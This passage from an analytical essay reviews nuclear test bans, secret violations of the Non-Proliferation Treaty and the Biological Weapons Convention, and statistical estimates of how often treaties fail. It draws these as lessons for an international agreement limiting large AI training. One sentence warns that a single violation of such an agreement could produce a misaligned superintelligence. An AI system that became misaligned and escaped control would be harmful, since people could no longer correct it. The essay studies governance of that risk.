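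The Soviet Union's preparations broke no promise, because it had promised only not to test. At the November meeting, officials looked for a clause that would ban preparations and concluded that nothing they could add to the draft treaty would work. One suggested that the United States prepare as well. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought this unworkable, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that it would be hard to prepare for tests the country had promised by treaty not to conduct. A halt to large AI training runs would allow similar preparations unless it also covered chips and research into algorithms, which is why the plan by Scher and colleagues restricts both.

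### Three inspections or seven

Instruments outside a country can pick up a nuclear explosion in the air, but in the early 1960s seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev hated the idea and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

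The two governments therefore argued over how many inspections to allow each year. American officials had started from 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on procedures. Each government was judging how much doubt it could accept, and Daley points out that neither got its number from seismology.

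The numbers still made a difference. Checking a fifth of the tremors with 20 inspections implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose secret tests are among those 100 and inspectors choose sites at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there are ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
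| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Seven inspections would have seriously deterred a long series of tests, but not a single test. Real inspectors would have been more effective than this suggests, since they would have gone to the most suspicious sites first. American data from the period also exaggerated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes, as Burr and Montford note, so part of the argument rested on a mistake.

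Agreement on the number of inspections might not have been enough. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban and in August 1963 signed a treaty that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where both countries could monitor tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

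### What went on underground

The 1963 treaty ended fallout from Soviet, American and British atmospheric tests, but France and China stayed out and continued to test in the atmosphere. The treaty hardly slowed weapons development. The Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in both 1978 and 1979, compared with 34 in 1958, the year the moratorium began. Khalturin and colleagues count 496 Soviet underground tests by 1990, including more than a hundred explosions for civil purposes such as engineering. The largest of the 496, in September 1973, released about 4.2 megatons.

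The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout, which also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. An AI agreement could similarly reduce pressure for broader limits if it covered large data centres but not smaller projects or algorithmic research.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about one twenty-eighth the size of the 1973 explosion. The treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts, and did not enter into force until 1990. Both governments had said they would respect the limit from March 1976, so they worked under the treaty for fourteen years before it entered into force.

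### A ban that 44 countries must ratify

The Soviet Union again stopped testing unilaterally in 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Its next pause lasted. The Soviet Union conducted its final test on 24 October 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in 1991 (Lewis 2018). Nuclear Weapon Archive counts this pause as the country's fifth. The United States followed in 1992.

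The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but allows experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 named countries ratify it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The rule kept the treaty from taking effect without the countries most able to build a bomb, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

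It also gave each of the 44 a veto. Even if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 10 per cent. In practice the decisions are linked, because rivals wait for one another. Nine of the 44 are now missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
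- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes, which is the highest bar to ratification in any democracy according to Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues in *Signed but Not Sealed*. Opponents argued that small secret tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing warheads.

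Researchers used a database of 128 arms control agreements to look for treaty features that explain why countries sign and then fail to ratify. Intrusive verification, procedures for settling disputes and the number of parties had no statistically significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratification. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers measured intrusiveness by counting verification mechanisms, which is crude because one surprise inspection can matter more than several data exchanges. They suspect that domestic politics decides most cases, but they cannot test that with their data.

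A signature has some legal weight without ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose, unless the country makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is weaker than the obligations of full membership and easier to escape. It doesn't apply to countries that never signed.

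India tested in May 1998, declaring five explosions over two days. Pakistan responded later that month, declaring six. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. Russia has not announced a test since revoking its ratification. Putin presented the revocation as matching the American position and said Russia would test only if the United States did.

### Trump's instruction and the charge against China

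On 30 October 2025, minutes before meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Gulf News' *US to begin nuclear tests after Russia tested nuclear-powered underwater drone* noted that he could have meant either nuclear explosions or flights of missiles that carry warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads, and does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clear up the confusion.

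In February 2026, the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out secret nuclear explosions and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had tried to hide the explosions because it knew they violated its commitments. The Los Angeles Times reported that China's ambassador called the charge unfounded and said China was keeping its promise to suspend testing.

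Outsiders have no good way to settle this. A country can weaken the seismic waves from an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban were pointing this out by the early 1960s, and Daley says it was a real problem, though hard to assess because it depended on the geology and on whether the country could hide the digging. The 1996 treaty allows members to demand on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Seismographs have improved greatly since 1963, when the superpowers could not agree on inspectors, but there are still no inspectors to check for very small explosions.

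The United States has been trying to improve detection of nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada. The blast was in a large cavity about 300 metres down and imitated a muffled nuclear test, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China. By early October 2026 no country had announced a nuclear explosion since Trump's instruction, and Washington had not said clearly whether it planned one.

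### Why the restraint has held

The law explains little of this record. The Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing before the treaty existed, and neither the Senate's vote nor Russia's revocation led to an announced test. But the treaty's preparatory organisation has built and runs a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, even though the treaty is not in force.

Lack of need probably explains the restraint better than anything else. The United States has carried out over 1,000 tests and has little to learn from another. The countries that have openly tested since 1996 were all new to nuclear weapons or had tested only once before. The same explanation fits the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961, when it thought it was behind and had new designs waiting. If the American charge of secret testing is true, it also fits China, which had carried out only about 45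 tests when it stopped.

The need for nuclear tests shrank in large part because of simulation. In 1958 Sakharov proposed that the Soviet Union replace many tests with calculations, but Khrushchev refused, and the computers of the time could not have done the job anyway. In November 1961 a committee under Seaborg told Kennedy that American designers had built on the results of earlier tests about as far as they safely could, and that further progress in most of the field required atmospheric tests. Today the American laboratories certify their warheads each year using supercomputers, component tests and experiments without a nuclear explosion, and they can check their models against decades of test data. A country that has done few tests has much less data for this.

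Detection mainly deters secret tests. The monitoring network detected North Korea's first explosion in 2006, although its yield was probably below one kiloton, so no government could expect to hide a series of large tests. But India, Pakistan and North Korea announced their tests, and detection matters to a government willing to test openly only if other countries punish it.

Concern for reputation has not always stopped countries from testing nuclear weapons. In 1961 the Soviet Union announced its tests two days before a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade. American analysts thought it expected some condemnation but also hoped frightened neutrals would press the West for concessions over Berlin. India offers better evidence that reputation can restrain a country. It has not tested since 1998, although some of its scientists doubted that its hydrogen bomb had worked properly, which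 gave it a technical reason to test again. The United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests, and in 2008 other countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology partly because it had promised not to test. Another test would put that trade at risk.

The strongest reason for the United States not to test may be that its rivals would learn from testing in response. The experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow a full American test and use the chance to catch up, and Russia has already said that it would answer an American test with its own. In the model used above for the INF Treaty, simulation lowers G, America's gain from testing, and China's shorter testing record raises R, the value to America of China's restraint. Restraint is therefore in America's interest as long as it believes China is also holding back. If American leaders concluded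 that China was already testing in secret, much of that reason would disappear.

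## Secret violation by members of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties

The American charge that China has carried out secret nuclear tests is unproven, but other countries have secretly broken arms control treaties while they were members. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all hid nuclear work from international inspectors. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. That convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are both still in force.

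### The bargain and what inspectors could see

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons but obliges them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may develop civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The NPT's withdrawal clause is much like the ABM Treaty's, but requires three months' notice.

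A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so a member can lawfully acquire much of what it needs to build a weapon, as long as it declares its nuclear material and doesn't turn it into weapons.

In 1990, IAEA inspectors measured the nuclear material a country had declared, checked their seals and cameras, and compared the results with the country's records. They could notice material missing from a declared plant, but had little chance of finding an undeclared one. Their agreements allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but the IAEA had never demanded one at an undeclared site.

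After the discoveries in Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must report on everything from uranium mines to centrifuge factories. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, since a few particles of enriched uranium on a wall can reveal what happened in a room. But the protocol is voluntary, so a country that is hiding nuclear work can refuse it.

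### Iraq, to 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found nothing wrong, while scientists in other buildings there were learning to enrich uranium. Iraq built its larger plants elsewhere. It relied mostly on calutrons, which enrich uranium using huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them as inefficient, so foreign analysts weren't looking for them.

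Iraq's nuclear weapons programme stayed hidden for about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With help from a defector and American intelligence, they caught up with a convoy that was moving calutron parts out of their reach, and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting.

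Defeat, sanctions and years of intrusive inspections ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq denied still having one, but it had lied before, so outsiders could not be sure that the programme was over. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly because they believed Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. American investigators then searched the country and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

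### North Korea, from the 1993 notice to the 2006 test

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but kept inspectors out until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times over about three years, so it probably had more than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect.

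The United States considered bombing the reactor, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in reply. Instead, the two governments agreed in 1994 that North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors it had been building. But it secretly bought enrichment equipment from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

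The deal collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 announced it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The other members had had fourteen years to act since the suspicious samples, but the time was of little use because they had no acceptable response. None of them was willing to risk a war, and China would not support sanctions severe enough to threaten the North Korean government.

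### Libya, to 2003

Libya joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and began undeclared nuclear work in the early 1980s. From 1997 it bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network, which also supplied drawings for a bomb. Libya assembled only a few of the centrifuges and never enriched a significant amount of uranium.

Libya hid its nuclear weapons work for about twenty years. Western intelligence agencies had penetrated Khan's network, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. By then Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States for seven months. In December Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, announced that he was giving up the programme, and American aircraft soon flew much of the equipment out.

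The invasion of Iraq and Libya's wish to escape its isolation probably both contributed to its decision to disarm. Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion, which began at about the same time as the talks, but Libya had been trying to end its isolation since the 1990s, and sanctions had hurt its oil industry. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was then killed. That March, North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. Any government considering a similar bargain now has to take Gaddafi's fate into account.

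### Iran, from secret plants to the 2015 deal

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and began a secret centrifuge programme in 1985. In August 2002 an exile group revealed two undeclared sites, including a large enrichment plant at Natanz. PBS reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies this. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop enriching uranium.

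Under the 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol in exchange for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles.

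Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran had signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 without ratifying it, and stopped applying it in 2021 in response to the American exit. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

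Iran also began enriching uranium to 60 per cent uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Weapons use 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment needed to reach that level is done by 60 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Enriching to 60 per cent removes about 988 of the other 993, and going on to 90 per cent removes only about 4 more. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten.

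### The attacks and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which governs inspections. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in.

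Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan when the bombing started. Inspectors were due to visit the plant that day but had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes, but by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Since then, the only facility inspectors are known to have visited is the Bushehr power reactor, in September. An American-Iranian memorandum in June was meant to end the war and restart nuclear talks, but fighting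 resumed (Davenport, 2026). The 60 days set aside for a nuclear deal ended in August without one.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted for the move, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Russia and China can veto any action by the council. Council sanctions had already returned in 2025, though Iran says they have lapsed.

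The referral strengthened calls in Iran to leave the treaty. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill in March, and a lawmaker submitted another after the board's vote, according to Infobae. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider withdrawal, according to The Insider. But Iran was still a member in late November. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the government had not decided to leave and would respect its obligations while it remained a member, according to Profile, a Russian magazine. The final decision rests with the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

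### Iran's account, and what a breach proves

Iran says its programme is peaceful and blames the attacks for the loss of inspection. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reports that its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies bomb inspected sites and then use the disruption "as a pretext to issue a resolution". Iran's mission in Vienna argued in November that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime and that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, could use inspection data to choose targets. NIAC's *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency* reports that Iran also says it cannot account for some of its material because it is buried under rubble. Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of attacked sites while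 refusing to condemn the attacks.

These are serious reasons to keep inspectors out of bombed sites during a war, but weaker reasons to refuse to answer questions about sites that have not been attacked. They also cannot explain the uranium traces that the agency has been asking about since 2019. Iran told the agency that it remained committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allow. The agency has suggested starting with gradual technical steps, but on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

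Failing to account for nuclear material breaks the safeguards agreement, but it does not show that a government has decided to build a bomb. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent does not show this either, since the NPT sets no limit on enrichment, although Iran has no convincing civilian use for so much of it. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that they did not think Iran was building a weapon. According to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the stock could supply up to ten bombs but said this did not mean Iran had one. But without inspections, outsiders would have much less warning if Iran did decide to build one.

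### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. At the conference in New York in April and May 2026, they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text to the members.

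The review conference had other problems besides Iran. The five recognised nuclear powers removed specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and a paragraph about North Korea was dropped, apparently because Russia objected. But in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

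Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong. The treaty's obligations don't depend on these documents, as the UN's disarmament chief pointed out after the conference. The members also failed to agree on one in 1980, 1990 and 2005. But they had never before failed three times in a row, and the next conference is not until 2031.

### The Soviet biological programme

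The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under the cover of a civilian drug and vaccine organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

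The programme's scale became clear only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments kept their complaints private, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence and banned it. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit, but the visits ended within a few years and never included the main military laboratories. The United States still maintains that Russia has a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

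The Biological Weapons Convention failed from the start to restrain its most powerful member, though its formal survival was never in doubt. Members spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The objection had some force, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work with equipment that also makes vaccines.

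### How cheating came to light and what stopped it

| Secret programme | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | Main source of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | War, then a defector |
| North Korea, plutonium | About 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Inspectors' samples |
| North Korea, uranium | Late 1990s | 2002 | About 5 | American intelligence |
| Libya | Early 1980s | 2003 | About 20 | Intelligence and Libya's own disclosure |
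| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group |
| Soviet Union, biological | 1975 | 1989 | 14 | A defector |

The Soviet programme began before 1975 but became a violation only in that year. The programmes in the table stayed hidden for about eleven years on average, and routine inspection exposed only one of them. The true average may be longer, because the table cannot include undiscovered programmes. Most of the listed programmes also predate the Additional Protocol, which would have made the Iraqi and Iranian plants harder to hide.

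Inspection alone has never stopped a determined government, but it has made other measures more effective. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found and destroyed much more of the weapons programme than the wartime bombing had. Sanctions penalised cheating and gave Libya and Iran a reason to bargain, but they were slow and did not stop North Korea, whose rulers could pass the hardship on to their people.

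Bargains probably achieved the most restraint for the least harm. The deal with North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, and under the 2015 deal Iran shipped out almost all of its enriched uranium. But bargains only last if governments that distrust each other keep their commitments. North Korea cheated on its deal, and the United States abandoned the one with Iran while Iran was complying.

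Bombing can destroy a reactor quickly, but its longer-term results vary. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under inspection. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid led Iraq to pursue a much more determined secret programme, which inspectors discovered ten years later. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had built in secret, and Syria is not known to have built another. That raid did nothing to discourage inspection, because the IAEA had not known about the reactor.

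### Do attacks on inspected sites strengthen the regime?

Supporters of the strikes on Iran can point out that it had enough uranium for about ten bombs after two decades of diplomacy and sanctions. They can also cite North Korea, which built nuclear weapons when nobody used force to stop it. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the war by arguing that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon, one way or the other". If other governments conclude that building up a similar stock of uranium invites attack, fewer of them may try.

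But a threat encourages compliance only if compliance makes a country safer. Suppose a government expects a 30 per cent chance of attack if it keeps inspectors out and 5 per cent if it lets them in. It has a strong reason to admit them. If it expects a 30 per cent chance either way, inspection gives it no protection and may help the attackers find their targets. In a statement calling for withdrawal, 130 Iranian lawmakers argued similarly that inspection had "brought not the slightest security", according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*.

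Iran had not fully complied with its obligations, so other countries need not conclude from its case that inspection is useless. But the first attack came a day after the IAEA board found Iran in noncompliance, before the Security Council could consider the finding. Iraq, Libya and Iran were attacked when they had no nuclear weapons, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it acquired them. A government that already fears an attack could reasonably conclude that it should build faster and hide its work better.

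The strikes wrecked much of Iran's enrichment industry but left inspectors unable to say where the country's uranium is. If all 440.9 kilograms are buried and out of reach, the attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years. If Iran has moved a tenth of that to a small secret plant, it has enough for one bomb and the IAEA would probably not know. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that military attacks set the programme back but cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. On the evidence so far, the attacks have weakened the inspection regime.

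### Why the treaty outlived its defectors

The NPT had 191 members at the time of the 2026 conference, by the UN's count, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. The ABM and INF treaties could not survive the departure of either main party, because each limited its weapons in return for the other doing the same. Libya's cheating hardly changed most NPT members' reasons for staying non-nuclear, since few of them feared a Libyan bomb. Many members had never wanted nuclear weapons, and some that could easily have built them had chosen not to.

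Secret violators also had reasons to stay in the treaties. Membership gave them access to civilian technology and made their denials more believable, while leaving would have revealed their intentions. Iran's parliament can use withdrawal as a threat partly because other governments would see it as a step towards a bomb. A treaty can therefore keep nearly all its members even while several of them are violating it.

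Discovering violations sometimes led countries to strengthen the rules. The discovery of Iraq's secret program led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led the Security Council in 2004 to require every country to control exports of sensitive technology. Countries could make these changes because the first violations did limited damage. North Korea's bomb was a serious failure, but it did not cause a global catastrophe or stop the rest of the treaty from working. The members of an AI agreement might have no chance to correct it after the first successful violation if that violation produced a misaligned superintelligence.

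## Estimating yearly failure rates from the historical record

The treaty histories supply enough dates to estimate a yearly failure rate, but the estimate ranges from under 1 per cent to about 7 per cent, depending on the treaties included and the definition of failure. Large studies of treaties and alliances help to narrow that range, although most of them counted something else.

### Failures divided by years

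If a failure rate is constant, the best estimate of it is

λ = d/T

where d is the number of regimes in the sample that failed and T is the total number of years for which the regimes were exposed to failure. This follows from the survival formula:

1. A regime that is still working after t years had a chance of exp(−λt) of getting that far.
2. A regime that failed at age t got that far and then failed, which has a chance proportional to λ exp(−λt).
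3. Multiplying these terms for every regime in the sample gives λ to the power d, times exp(−λT).
4. That product is largest when λ = d/T, so this is the rate that makes the observed record most probable.

A surviving regime therefore adds years to T but nothing to d. Statisticians call such a regime "censored", because nobody knows yet how long it will last. Leaving out the survivors makes regimes look fragile, and treating survivors as if they had failed today counts failures that have not happened.

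Luck makes a large difference when there are few failures. If four failures are observed, the usual 95 per cent range for the failure rate runs from a rate that would produce 1.09 failures on average to one that would produce 10.24, so the top is more than nine times the bottom. The chance of four or more failures is 1 in 40 at the bottom of the range, as is the chance of four or fewer at the top.

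### Four endings or eleven treaties

The ABM Treaty lasted 29.7 years, the INF Treaty 31.2 and New START 15. Open Skies had been in force for 18.9 years when the United States left. That makes four endings in about 95 treaty-years, or 4.2 per cent a year. This rate is biased upward because all four treaties were selected for having ended or lost a main party.

Seven other well-known treaties are still in force. They are the Antarctic Treaty (since 1961), the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970), the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor (1972), the Biological Weapons Convention (1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997). By the middle of 2026 they had been in force for a combined 377 years. Including them with the earlier treaties gives four endings in a combined total of about 472 years, or 0.85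 per cent a year.

| Sample and definition of failure | Failures | Years | Yearly rate | 95% range | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ended treaties, legal end or American exit | 4 | 95 | 4.2% | 1.2–10.8% | 12% |
| All eleven, legal end or American exit | 4 | 472 | 0.85% | 0.2–2.2% | 65% |
| Four ended treaties, first serious violation | 4 | 57 | 7.0% | 1.9–18% | 3% |
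| All eleven, first serious violation | 7 | 327 | 2.1% | 0.9–4.4% | 34% |

The last two rows count a treaty as failed at its first serious violation. The ABM Treaty then fails in about 1979, when the Soviet Union was starting to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the INF Treaty in 2008, when Russia allegedly began testing its missile. New START fails in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in about 1982, because of Iraq, and the Biological Weapons Convention on its first day. The Chemical Weapons Convention fails in 2014, when, according to international investigators, Syria carried out chlorine attacks a year after joining. Syria denied it. The date for Open Skies is unchanged because the dispute over Russian flight restrictions was less clear-cut.

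Counting violations as failures raises the rate for the eleven treaties two and a half times. This count probably overstates how badly they failed, since the Soviet Union never finished the radar and Iraq never built a bomb. It may still be the better count for an AI agreement, whose members might get no second chance.

Even the seven survivors do not show that the failure rate is near zero. If the true rate were 0.8 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no endings in 377 years, and a regime would have only a 45 per cent chance of lasting a century.

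### One defector among many

Most studies count departures by members rather than failures of regimes, and the two rates can differ greatly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has averaged roughly 160 members since 1970, which gives about 9,000 member-years. Five members ran serious secret nuclear programmes in that time: Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria. That is one violator for every 1,800 member-years, or 0.056 per cent per member a year, which makes the treaty look very safe.

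The treaty has survived because one violator does not defeat its purpose. If any one of the 190 members could defeat it, the yearly failure rate would be 190 times the rate for a single member, or nearly 11 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a decade without a new violator is about 35 per cent, and the chance of fifty years without one is about half of 1 per cent.

Multiplying by the number of members assumes that they are all equally likely to defect, but most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never had the means or the wish to build a bomb. Similarly, an AI agreement might have 190 members, only ten of which could train a dangerous system. If each of those ten had a 0.5 per cent chance of defecting each year, the regime's failure rate would be 5 per cent, and the other 180 would hardly affect it. If cheaper technology then raised the number of capable members to forty, the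 rate would rise to 20 per cent, even though each capable member's chance of defecting had stayed the same.

### What the large studies counted

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first systematic count of treaty withdrawals. Using the records of the United Nations and other treaty offices, he found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. He left out bilateral treaties, partly because one withdrawal ends them. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals equalled 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of all ratifications made up to then, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent per membership a year. At 0.15 per cent a year, a treaty with 190 members would lose a member about every three and a half years, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lost at most one in 56 years.

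Many of these exits do not signal a breakdown. Helfer notes that some governments were clearing out obsolete treaties, and that others left an old agreement automatically when they joined its replacement. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted only unilateral exits, in which one country leaves while the others remain bound. He found 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties. That is 0.8 exits per 100 ratifications, compared with 4.8 in Helfer's data. The sixfold gap shows how much the definition of an exit can matter, although the two datasets also cover different treaties.

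Schmidt mainly studied how leaving a treaty affects the country that leaves. He compared how often other countries ratified agreements with that country before and after its exit. Over the next seven years, the treaty's remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing country, while countries outside the treaty showed no similar drop. This drop is part of L, the political loss from leaving, in the model used above for the INF Treaty. A loss of that size would probably not stop a government from leaving a treaty to get a weapon it badly wanted.

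Military alliances are closer to arms control than most of the treaties in these counts, because they are promises about security that governments may regret when circumstances change. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, followed 304 alliances between pairs of countries, all formed between 1816 and 1989, and recorded how each one ended:

| Outcome | Alliances |
|---|---|
| A member broke the terms or left early | 105 |
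| The members renegotiated the main obligations | 75 |
| The alliance ended on schedule or achieved its purpose | 47 |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 |
| Still in force at the end of 2001, or renewed with the same obligations | 44 |

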